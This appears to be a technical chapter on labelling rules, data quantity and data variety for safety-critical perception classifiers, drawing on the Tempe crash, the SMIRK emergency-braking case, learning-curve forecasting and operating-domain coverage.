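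Some category definitions need a numerical limit. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset that accepts pedestrians up to 70% hidden, and tests the limit with values such as 69.9% and 70.1%. Labellers can hardly judge a tenth of a percentage point by eye. More importantly, a person who is 75% hidden behind a parked car is still in danger. A limit like this can define what the dataset covers, but the people it leaves out need some other protection, such as a lower speed near parked cars.

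Longer instructions are not necessarily clearer. In interviews for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), one practitioner objected to guidelines of 140 pages. Another reported that labellers had to mark "relevant" pedestrians without a strict definition, and that they interpreted the word differently from one another. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends that experts look for ambiguous cases in the data and record in the labelling procedure how to treat them. A short rule with a growing list of decided cases is probably easier to use than instructions meant to cover every case in advance.

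### When labellers disagree

*Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) distinguishes label errors ("noise") from ambiguity, where the right answer is not fully observable. Ambiguity may come from the picture or from a labelling guide that allows several readings.

Repeated votes help to distinguish labelling mistakes from fair disagreement. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), five people labelled each road user. The researchers usually treated a four-to-one vote as one person's mistake, but they accepted three votes for "grey" and two for "unknown" as fair disagreement about a car's colour. This fits the pattern that independent mistakes would produce. If each of five labellers makes a mistake on 5% of yes-or-no questions, about 20% of objects get a four-to-one vote and only about 2% get a three-to-two vote. If 10% of a project's objects have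 three-to-two votes, mistakes at that rate can't explain that many, and the team should look at the pictures and the labelling guide.

A new ruling can settle disagreement about the guide, but not disagreement caused by an unclear image. For pedestrians, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) identifies distance, poor light and crowds as common sources of disagreement and suggests soft labels as a remedy. A soft label records the share of votes for a class, so 8 votes out of 11 become 0.73 instead of a plain "pedestrian". *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) used 11 votes for most objects and up to 44 for some others. Fewer than 1% of objects ended in a tie for first place, but that figure understates the ambiguity because it excludes close votes such as six to five.

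Agreement among labellers can also mislead. If five people all label a dark blur a pedestrian because it is on a zebra crossing, their label is unanimous but depends partly on the crossing.

### Hard negatives and the width of the class

A hard negative is an example outside the category that closely resembles examples inside it, such as the umbrella in the school's rule. Without hard negatives, "long dark object in a hand" fits the data as well as "gun" does. The team should collect examples of every look-alike the rule names, in the same places and weather as the guns, so that place and weather don't become confounds.

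The team also has to choose between one broad class, such as "person on the road", and several narrow ones, such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist". Narrow classes are useful if the system treats them differently, for example because a cyclist will probably continue along the lane while a pedestrian may cross it. But they can also split the detector's score for an ambiguous object. Suppose a detector scores a person pushing a bicycle at 0.40 for pedestrian, 0.35 for cyclist and 0.25 for background. If each class needs a score of 0.5, the detector reports nothing, although the broad class would have scored 0.75. Each narrow class also has fewer examples. A reasonable default is to label narrowly but base safety actions on the broad class, since a team can merge labels later but has to relabel the data to split them.

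### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed a woman. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the software classified her.

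| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
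| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the class determined the object's assumed goal. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane would generally follow it, while "other" objects would stay where they were. Pedestrians away from a crossing had no assumed goal. The software could still use such a person's speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian, which it never did with this woman. During the several seconds she was walking across the road, the software repeatedly changed her class, and each time it disregarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object.

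The border between the classes did so much harm because the software's prediction of an object's path depended on its class. Software that tracked one moving object, whatever its class, would have had a much better chance of predicting where the pedestrian was going. People at Uber also knew that pedestrians crossed the road away from crossings. Their cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met such pedestrians and were trained to expect them, but the software was not designed to account for them.

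Recognition was only part of the failure. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver who braked fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection could have stopped in time. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking system. Volvo's simulations suggested that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. When Uber's software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second to guard against false alarms. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because its designers had reserved hard braking for collisions it could still prevent. The NTSB listed other contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, the drug-impaired pedestrian's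 crossing, and Arizona's weak oversight.

Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through newer software, which kept an object's history and accounted for people crossing anywhere. The company told the NTSB that this version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The newer software also contained other changes, so the rerun doesn't show how much the new treatment of pedestrians contributed.

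### From hazard to data in SMIRK

Uber's operators knew about a hazard that the software was not designed to handle. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, describes how to reflect such knowledge in the data. The team starts with a hazard of the whole system, then works out what the classifier must achieve to control it, and then what the data must contain. The guidance warns of a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly intend and what the requirements state. In one example, "identify a pedestrian" becomes a requirement that the box around the person be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

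*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its radar reports any object the car will hit within 4 seconds. A camera-based detector then checks whether the object is a pedestrian, and an anomaly detector rejects pictures that differ too much from the training data.

The researchers deliberately kept the operating conditions narrow. SMIRK is for single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing or moving in a straight line. People sitting or lying on the road are excluded. At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in several of the requirements.

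The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake for something harmless ("ghost braking", as the team called it), which the driver could not counteract. The table traces each hazard through to the results on the verification data, which the developers had not used.

| | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| Performance requirement | Miss at most 7% within 50 m | At most 1 false detection per 1,000 images within 80 m |
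| Data requirements (examples) | Upright people at 10 to 100 m, from all angles, standing to running | Non-pedestrian objects of types that may appear on the road |
| Detector alone | 0.18% | 2.1 per 1,000 |
| With anomaly detector | 3.2% | 0.15 per 1,000 |

The numbers in the requirements are the weak part of this chain. SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy. Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from an illustrative example in AMLAS, rather than deriving it from an acceptable risk of injury, and then checked it in their own tests. That is understandable in a demonstrator, but the builder of a real car would have to justify the figure.

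The researchers scripted 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with plain shapes. They put different figures in the development and verification data, so the final test used a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, all absent from training. The detector alone produced too many false detections, about half of them on pyramids and half on children. The detections on children counted as false because their boxes overlapped the true boxes too little, even though there was a child inside.

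The anomaly detector rejected all the plain shapes, but it also rejected some pedestrians. Misses of the construction worker rose from 54 to 2,600 in about 67,600 pictures, while misses of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. The development data had three adults in casual or business clothes and no construction worker, which probably explains the difference. The overall miss rate still met the requirement, so averaging over all pedestrians hid the problem with the construction worker, the only figure who works on the road.

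When the researchers ran the whole system in the simulator, SMIRK never braked for a plain shape. It began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and prevented 23 collisions. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian started 20 metres or less from the car.

We can infer little about real roads from this last result because, as Borg and colleagues warn, simulated data provide weak negative examples. Nothing appears in a simulated scene unless somebody adds it. The development pictures therefore showed very little besides pedestrians, road and fields, and only 0.23% included a cylinder. Even those few cylinders were essential for the detector to learn to tell people from plain shapes. A real country road has signposts, bins, deer and perhaps a scarecrow, and success with pyramids is poor evidence that the detector can tell any of these from people. The researchers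 regard it as an open question how to specify negative examples for simulated data.

### Categories that a picture does not show

SMIRK's category, a person on a road, is visible to a camera. But whether someone is a combatant, is a medic or has surrendered can depend on facts outside the picture, such as group membership, orders or what happened a minute earlier, and more pictures cannot supply those facts.

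Suppose a camera shows men in civilian clothes carrying rifles. In this region 60% of them are fighters and the rest are guards or herders, and the pictures of the two do not differ in any systematic way. A classifier must give the same answer to the same picture. If it always answers "fighter", it is wrong 40% of the time, and if it always answers "not a fighter", it is wrong 60% of the time. More generally, let η(*x*) be the share of cases with picture *x* that belong to the category. Then every classifier has an error rate on *x* of at least

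$$\min\big(\eta(x),\; 1-\eta(x)\big)$$

More data only improve the estimate of η. The standard error of the 60% is about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 labelled pictures and 0.05 points with a million, but the best possible accuracy is 60% in both cases.

The labels in such a project have to come from somewhere else, such as intelligence reports. If a classifier still scores 90% on test data from the same source as its training data, the most likely explanation is a confound. For example, the pictures of fighters may have come from a different drone or valley.

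A system can use more than single pictures. Video can show a man firing, or dropping his rifle and raising his hands, and other sensors and maps can add more. The limit applies only to the information the classifier receives, so extra information can improve its accuracy. Suppose 60 of 100 men are fighters, and half of the fighters but only 5% of the other men move with an armed unit. This cue is then present for 30 fighters and 2 others, and absent for 30 fighters and 38 others. A classifier that uses it is right about 68 men instead of 60. It still misses half the fighters and wrongly marks two men, and more examples of the same kind would not change that.

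Surrender is relatively easy to recognise because people usually try to signal it. Other cues can have several explanations. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* describes strikes on civilian cars in Kabul in 2021 and southern Lebanon in 2023, both after people had loaded water jugs into them. The article raises the possibility that software matched the loading to a pattern from past car bombs, but acknowledges that it is impossible to know how the targets were selected. Aid workers can resemble a military unit because they often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles and stay in contact with armed groups.

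A human can supply some of the missing facts, but only with enough time and a source other than the picture the classifier used. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target. They argue that states should test the model together with its data, operators, command structure and working pace, because a model that does well on a static test may behave differently under such pressure. This seems right for categories that depend on outside facts, because testing the classifier alone cannot show whether anyone will obtain those facts.

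### Protected emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal make a protected status visible, so recognising them is an ordinary visual task. An article in Just Security argues that armed forces should test for it. It proposes that the US Defense Department require pass/fail tests, which targeting software would fail if it recommended a strike when an emblem was present. Commanders would also have to confirm before deployment that the software had passed tests covering local aid groups and civilian conditions. The article says that emblems appear to be missing from military training data or treated as background. This is an inference, but the proposed tests would be useful even if it is wrong.

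"Bears an emblem" and "is protected" are different categories. Fighters may misuse an emblem, aid workers may carry only their organisation's logo, and the list of such logos is long and changes over time. Most civilians carry no mark. An emblem should therefore block a strike recommendation, but the absence of one should never count in favour of a strike.

Such a rule lets an opponent shield military vehicles by misusing emblems. According to the article, this misuse does not remove the duty to protect civilians. That answers the legal point, but commanders still need a procedure for suspected misuse. The procedure should require evidence beyond the image itself.

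The sensor limits this task too. An emblem one metre across is only about three pixels wide in an image at 30 cm per pixel, a thermal camera may not show the paint, and an emblem on a roof is invisible from the side. The definition should therefore state the distances, angles and sensors for which the software must recognise an emblem. The data should include faded and partly covered emblems, along with hard negatives such as red-and-white flags and shop signs. If an image is too poor to show whether an emblem is present, its label should be "cannot tell" rather than "no emblem".

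## Estimating how many training examples are needed, and how varied

Once a team has a labelling rule, it has to decide how much data to collect. Learning theory has formulas for estimating this, but for deep networks the estimates are usually far larger than anyone could collect. In practice, teams train on growing portions of the data they have, measure how fast the error falls, and extrapolate. Both kinds of estimate apply only to more data of the same kind, so the team also has to consider how varied the data are.

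### A bound from learning theory

Suppose that training picks one rule from a fixed list of |H| possible rules. A rule's training error is its share of mistakes on the *n* training examples, and its true error is its share of mistakes on all the inputs it could meet. A standard result requires

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With this many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that no rule on the list has a true error more than ε above its training error. Here ε is the gap the team will tolerate, and δ is the risk of an unlucky sample. The number of rules matters because training chooses a rule after seeing the examples, and a longer list is more likely to contain a rule that fits them by luck.

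For 1,000 rules, a gap of one percentage point and a 5% risk, the formula gives about 50,000 examples. A network with 25 million 32-bit weights can take 2^800,000,000 different forms, for which the formula gives 2.8 trillion examples. With a million examples, it guarantees only that the network's true error is at most about 1,700 percentage points above its training error. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because no error can exceed 100%. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) lists several bounds that are more refined but also become vacuous for networks of the size people use on ImageNet.

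One refinement replaces the number of rules with the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. According to *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017), this grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers times a logarithm. For 25 million weights and 50 layers, the first two factors already give 1.25 billion. Trained networks show this flexibility in practice. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) cites an experiment in which networks reached over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet pictures with completely random labels.

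Ordinary networks need far fewer examples than this because training favours some rules over others, but that preference is hard to turn into a useful bound. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) describes models for which any bound of this general type is nearly vacuous. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that this remains true even if one counts only the accurate rules that gradient descent reaches.

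Compressing the network gives a smaller gap. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reports compressing an ImageNet network to 46.3 kilobytes. There are about 2^370,000 possible descriptions of that length, so with ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures the formula above gives a gap of 32 percentage points. This is no longer vacuous, but it is still too large to be useful for a pedestrian detector.

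Even a tight bound would have the same limitation as a test on data from the same source. It would also hold for a rule that classified the tank photographs by sunshine, as long as the weather kept matching the label.

### Fitting a learning curve

The practical method is to train the classifier on subsets of different sizes, test it each time on the same held-back examples, and fit a curve:

$$\text{error}(n) = a\,n^{-b} + c$$

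Here *a* sets the overall level, *b* is how fast the error falls, and *c* is the floor that remains with unlimited data. Suppose the error is 20% with 1,000 examples, 10% with 10,000 and 5% with 100,000. Each tenfold increase in data halves the error, so *b* = log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30, and with no floor *a* = 1.6. Reducing the error from 5% to 1% takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 halvings, so it needs 10^2.32 ≈ 210 times as much data, or about 21 million examples.

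This forecast is very sensitive to the last measurement. With a test set of 5,000 examples, chance alone typically moves a measured error of 5% by about 0.3 percentage points. The table shows how the curve passing exactly through the three points changes when only the last point moves.

| Measured error at 100,000 | Floor *c* | Examples needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 0 | 21 million |
| 5.1% | 0.4% | 74 million |
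| 5.3% | 1.1% | no number is enough |

A team with these measurements can't tell whether it needs 21 million examples or a better camera. To find out, it would need more points on the curve, several runs per point and a larger test set.

Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, measured the errors in such forecasts on seven vision tasks. On ImageNet, their network needed about 900,000 pictures to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four kinds of curve to results from up to 600,000 pictures. The curves predicted the accuracy at 900,000 to within 1 to 6 points, but their estimates of the number of pictures needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000. Learning curves are flat, so a small error in predicted accuracy becomes a large error in the number of pictures. With *b* = 0.30, the required number varies with the target error to the power −3.3, so a curve that predicts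 an error rate a tenth too low leads the team to collect about 30% too little data.

Forecasts from a small first batch were much worse. Starting from 10% of ImageNet and collecting once, a team that followed the power-law curve would in the worst case have ended up with 43% of the data it needed. Refitting the curve after each of five rounds of collection raised this to 85%. Mahmood and colleagues then aimed slightly above the target accuracy, by a margin that would have been enough on an earlier dataset, and this raised the figure to 107%. The margin is risky with only one round, because in one driving task it led to about 25 times the necessary data. Five rounds with a margin seem a sensible default, as long as each round samples the same conditions.

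Some curves don't have this shape. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a large database of learning curves, shows that more of them than previously thought have stretches where extra data increase the error or where the improvement speeds up. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes the accuracy of extrapolation as variable. But for large pretrained models on chest X-rays, *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) reports that the slope of the curve at just 50 examples correlated strongly with the level where performance eventually flattened out. Pretraining may explain the difference, since such a model has less left to learn. The formula matters too. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026) fits logarithmic curves to accuracy on motion-sensor data, which may work within the measured range, but a logarithm has no upper limit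 and will eventually predict an accuracy above 100%.

Even a perfectly fitted learning curve can't predict error under conditions missing from its data. Suppose the team collects 21 million examples, all in daylight, and reaches 1% error. If a tenth of the pictures in use are taken at night and the classifier gets 40% of those wrong, its error in use is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%.

### The learning curve of a crash detector

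*VZCrash* (Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent learning curve from a safety task, measured both on test data from the same source as the training data and on events from a working fleet. The detectors use a vehicle's acceleration to identify crashes. The dataset has about 31,000 crashes and 158,000 other events, including potholes, near-misses and trailers being coupled. The researchers trained several networks on 1% to 100% of the training data and compared them with a simple rule that uses only the peak acceleration. They measured average precision, which is high if the detector scores real crashes above other events.

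On the same-source test, training on 1% of the data, or about 200 crashes, was enough to beat the simple rule, which scored 89.6%. The best networks reached about 97.5% with all the data, and their scores were still rising slightly as data was added. The researchers then tested the networks on 735,000 harsh-driving events that about 123,000 vehicles recorded over 48 hours, only 143 of which they confirmed as crashes. The best network's average precision fell to about 86%, and two of the three networks trained on 1% of the data fell below 50%, worse than the simple rule.

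The next table gives the number of false alarms among the fleet events when the threshold is low enough to find 108 of the 143 crashes. All the networks in the table have the same design.

| Detector | Crashes in training | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | none | 780 |
| Network, 1% of data | about 220 | 561 |
| Network, 5% of data | about 1,100 | 70 |
| Network, all data | about 22,400 | 10 |

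A power law fitted to the results for 1% and 5% of the data would have predicted one or two false alarms with all the data, but there were ten. The extra data were still clearly worth having, and the same-source test greatly understated their value. When non-crashes outnumber crashes by 5,100 to 1, a small difference in the false-alarm rate means hundreds of false alarms.

Only part of the drop from 97.5% to 86% is a failure to cope with new conditions, because average precision falls when the events of interest become rarer, even if the detector handles each kind of event as well as before. The fleet results may also be too favourable, because people reviewed only the 1,000 events that the models scored highest. A crash that all the models scored low would not appear among the 143.

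### What makes a dataset complex

Two tasks with the same number of categories can need very different amounts of data. One reason is that classes can overlap, as with the armed fighters and herders who look alike in pictures. This overlap sets the floor *c*, which more examples can't lower.

Variation within a class mostly affects how quickly the error falls. A parking barrier looks much the same everywhere, so a few hundred examples may cover most of what a detector will encounter. Pedestrians vary in size, clothing, posture and what they carry, so a detector learns less from each picture about the others. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) explains that *b* tends to be small in high-dimensional problems, where inputs can differ in many ways, so doubling the data helps little. It also shows that the shape of a learner's curve can depend on how often the various cases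 occur.

The number of training examples needed depends on how common each subtype of a class is. Suppose a class consists of 1,000 equally common subtypes. The share of new cases whose subtype is missing from *n* training examples is about e^(−*n*/1,000), which is 37% for 1,000 examples and less than 0.01% for 10,000. Real classes usually have a few common subtypes and a long tail of rare ones. If there are 50,000 subtypes and the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*, the missing share is 37% for 5,000 examples and still 17% for 50,000.

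Feldman uses this second distribution to explain why networks memorise individual examples. With 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one of their subtype. A single scarecrow in the training data, for instance, doesn't show whether scarecrows make up one case in 50,000 or one in ten million. If they make up one in 50,000, memorising the label will help classify future cases, and there are enough such subtypes for this to matter. With ten equally common labels, Feldman calculates that the lowest possible error is 15%, which comes from subtypes missing from the training data, and that a learner which doesn't fit the single examples has an error about 7 points higher.

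Feldman counts a label as memorised if the trained model gets the example right but would probably have got it wrong without training on it. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) tested the idea on real networks and found that some memorised examples considerably improve accuracy on similar-looking test pictures. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare cases can also help with new combinations of familiar features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

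This seems to conflict with the earlier examples in which a classifier used a confound and memorised the exceptions. The difference is what Feldman calls coupling, where getting one example of a subtype right makes the model more likely to get the others right. A network can reach zero training error by memorising a waterbird on land from the shape of its bill or from a chance pattern of pixels, but only the bill shape will help it recognise the next waterbird on land.

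A team can estimate how much of the tail its data is missing. If it collects examples independently, the share whose subtype occurs only once in the data roughly equals the share of new cases whose subtype is missing from the data (the Good–Turing estimate). For example, if 60 of 2,000 gun pictures each show a combination of weapon, grip and cover that no other picture in the set shows, about 3% of new gun pictures will show a combination the set lacks. To have a 95% chance of including a particular subtype, a team needs about 3/*p* examples, where *p* is the subtype's frequency. For a subtype that makes up one in 10,000 pictures, that is 30,000 pictures. Staging such a case usually costs less than collecting pictures until one turns up.

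### Ten times more from the same places

Adding training examples does not remove a confound if they come from the same places as the old ones. If the tank collection with 5% exceptions grows tenfold to 10,000 photographs, 9,500 follow the sun rule and 500 don't, so the rule is still right in 95% of them. The extra exceptions may help, since 500 are harder to memorise than 50, but if they all come from the same two cloudy days, the network can learn to recognise those days instead.

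Robot experiments have measured the effects of the number of examples and the number of environments separately. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), people used hand-held grippers to demonstrate tasks such as pouring water. They gave 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, using a different object in each. The researchers trained robots on different numbers of environments and different shares of the demonstrations, then tested them in eight new environments with new objects. The shortfall from a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of environments. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment, or totals of about 400, 800 and 1,600 for 8, 16 and 32 environments.

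The researchers used this recipe of 32 environments with 50 demonstrations each on two further tasks, and reached success rates of about 90% in new environments after one afternoon of data collection. They predict that a score of 0.99 on one of the original tasks would require 1,191 environments. They fitted no floor because they had only six data points, so this forecast is as fragile as the one for 21 million examples.

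A classifier team can draw the same kind of curve by plotting the error at sites left out of training against the number of training sites. If the error is 20% with 5 sites, 14% with 10 and 10% with 20, then *b* is about 0.5 and the team can expect to need about 80 sites to reach 5%. A curve plotted against the number of frames from the same 20 sites could look much better and still not show how well the classifier works at new sites.

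### What made CLIP robust

CLIP is an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. It became known for its robustness to changes in the test data. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, but CLIP lost about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated possible causes, including the captions, the training method, and the number and kind of pictures.

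Fang and colleagues measured *effective robustness*, which is a model's accuracy on a shifted test minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score. To test whether captions made CLIP robust, they recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained one model on the pictures with text and another on the same pictures with class labels. The two were about equally robust, and neither came close to CLIP. The researchers then trained a network on 15 million pictures from the photo site Flickr, without the captions, and fine-tuned it with labels obtained by a simple search of the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection, and its effective robustness was similar. They conclude that CLIP's robustness came mainly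 from the kind of pictures it was trained on.

They ruled out the number of pictures by citing earlier studies, without running their own experiment. In those studies, training on random subsets changed a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. The number of pictures can still matter to a builder, because more data can raise accuracy on the ordinary and the shifted test together.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) later reported that CLIP stayed robust after the removal of training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures. But Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that this removal left millions of other drawings and paintings in the training data. They trained CLIP models on photographs only and compared them with models trained on equally large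 random samples of the web collection. On most tests with drawings, the photograph-only models were about 0.4 times as accurate as the others. This ratio hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also kept the total at 57 million images and replaced 13 million of the photographs with drawings and similar pictures. Accuracy on drawings rose from 17.8% to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs fell by less than one percentage point. This is probably the clearest evidence that more varied examples can improve accuracy when more examples of the same kind can't. The photographs were still useful, since models trained on more of them needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy.

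### When added variety brings a new confound

New kinds of data can also do harm. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on different mixtures of styles, keeping the datasets comparable in size, and then tested the models on sketches of a fixed set of classes.

| Training data | Accuracy on the sketches |
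|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, with sketches of other classes in the test's answer list | 28.1% |
| The same, with sketches of classes outside the answer list instead | 36.9% |
| With sketches of the tested classes too | 44.3% |

Adding sketches of some classes to the training data made the model slightly worse at recognizing sketches of the other classes. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes it had seen as sketches. A vehicle classifier could similarly learn that a thermal image always shows a tank if a team added thermal images of tanks but none of trucks.

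In medical data, adding training examples often lowers accuracy for some groups of patients. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital dataset, then added a second dataset and tested on data from both. They divided the test data into four groups by hospital and diagnosis. Accuracy in the worst group fell in 43% of 108 comparisons, even though the added data came from a hospital in the test. It fell in 51% when they kept the total number of X-rays constant.

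Their explanation is that hospitals differ in how common a disease is and in how their X-rays look. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the X-rays in one dataset and 1.3% in another, so in the combined data a mark typical of the first hospital becomes evidence of pneumonia. Of the 47 comparisons with a worse result, 37 had the pattern this would produce, with accuracy higher where the hospital was a correct clue to the diagnosis and lower where it was misleading. Adding data from another hospital nearly always helped in detecting an enlarged heart, which is easier to recognise, but seldom helped with pneumonia.

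*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same problem in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Three robot models trained on it were told to put a spoon on a towel but picked up a can of cola. The cola task came from a different laboratory's recordings, and Xing and colleagues attribute the mistake to visual cues such as background and viewpoint.

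They consider two sources that have no objects and no camera positions in common. Within each source, object and position are independent, but in the combined data they are linked, because both depend on the source. The strength of the link, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where *C* measures variety within the sources. It is the sum of four entropies, one for the objects and one for the camera positions in each source, and *k* equally common values have an entropy of log₂ *k*. With one object and one position per source, *C* = 0 and the link is perfect. With four of each, *C* = 8 and the link is 0.33. The number of recordings doesn't appear in the formula at all. Even at 0.33, though, each camera position still reveals which source a recording came from, and therefore which objects are possible.

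The sources have to overlap to weaken the link further. Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit that falls to zero when both sources contain all the same objects and positions, but the proportions matter too. Suppose object A and camera position A each appear in 90% of one source's recordings, while object B and position B each appear in 90% of the other's. Both sources contain both objects and both positions, yet the camera position matches the object in 82% of the combined recordings.

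In simulation, the researchers trained robot models on two such sources and tested them with the camera positions swapped. Models that had failed completely began to succeed when each source covered a wider range of camera positions or when the two ranges were closer together. But when the researchers increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 and gave each task its own position, each position identified a task, and one model's success rate dropped to zero even though the data were more varied.

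They also tried a remedy on a real robot that had learned to choose its action from the camera position rather than the instruction. After they added recordings of a third object from both camera positions, success on the swapped combinations rose from 20% to 75%, and they no longer saw the robot perform the wrong task because of the camera. The new recordings also enlarged the dataset, so this test didn't separate the effect of variety from that of the number of examples as clearly as the CLIP experiments did.

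For the school's gun detector, the same approach means filming guns and look-alikes in similar proportions at every site, rather than staging all the guns in one training hall. The team can add recordings at each site until the error at unseen sites stops falling, then spend the rest of the budget on new sites.

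## Checking that the data cover the operating conditions

A team that follows the advice to film at many sites still has to decide which sites to film, and in what light and weather. To do so, it has to describe the operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD), in a form it can count.

### From a list of conditions to a count

The team starts by listing the factors that could change what the sensor records, and divides each into levels. For a pedestrian detector, the list might look like this:

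| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| Weather | dry, rain, fog, snow |
| Distance | under 15 m, 15 to 30 m, 30 to 50 m, 50 to 80 m |
| Position | on a crossing, at the kerb, between parked cars, elsewhere on the road |
| Clothing | light, dark, patterned, reflective |
| Road | residential street, main road, country road, car park |

The team then estimates how often each level will occur in use, tags every recording with its levels, and counts the recordings at each level. It collects or stages the missing recordings and counts again, because a recording made to fill one gap also changes how often the levels of other factors occur. Abbaspour and colleagues describe this last step as a planning problem, in which the team tries to cover as many of the required conditions as possible while driving as few kilometres as possible.

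The choice of levels matters as much as the choice of factors. If night were a single level, pictures taken under street lamps could fill it even if none showed an unlit road. But each extra level increases the number of combinations to cover.

Six factors with four levels each have 4⁶ = 4,096 full combinations. A cheaper goal is pairwise coverage, which requires every level of each factor to occur at least once with every level of each other factor. The number of such pairs is

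$$\binom{6}{2} \times 4^2 = 15 \times 16 = 240$$

One recording contains 15 of these pairs, so covering all 240 takes at least 16 recordings, and about 20 well-chosen ones are enough. A team that wants 50 recordings of every pair needs at least 800. Waiting for the pairs to occur by chance takes far longer. If 2% of pedestrians appear in snow, 1% wear reflective clothing, and the two are independent, then one pedestrian in 5,000 has both, and a team would need to record about 250,000 pedestrians to expect 50 examples.

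Pairwise coverage doesn't protect against a hazard that needs three conditions at once. A detector may work in rain at night, with dark clothing at night and with dark clothing in rain, and still miss a person in dark clothing on a rainy night. Three factors with four levels each have 64 combinations, so a set of 20 recordings leaves out at least 44 of them. The team should therefore add the dangerous triples by hand. It can delete combinations that can't occur, such as a visible pedestrian 80 metres away in dense fog, but not those that are only rare.

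### Two goals that pull apart

Completeness is the degree to which the data contain the required combinations of operating conditions. Representativeness is the degree to which conditions occur in the data as often as they will in use. A dataset can have either property without the other, and increasing completeness often reduces representativeness.

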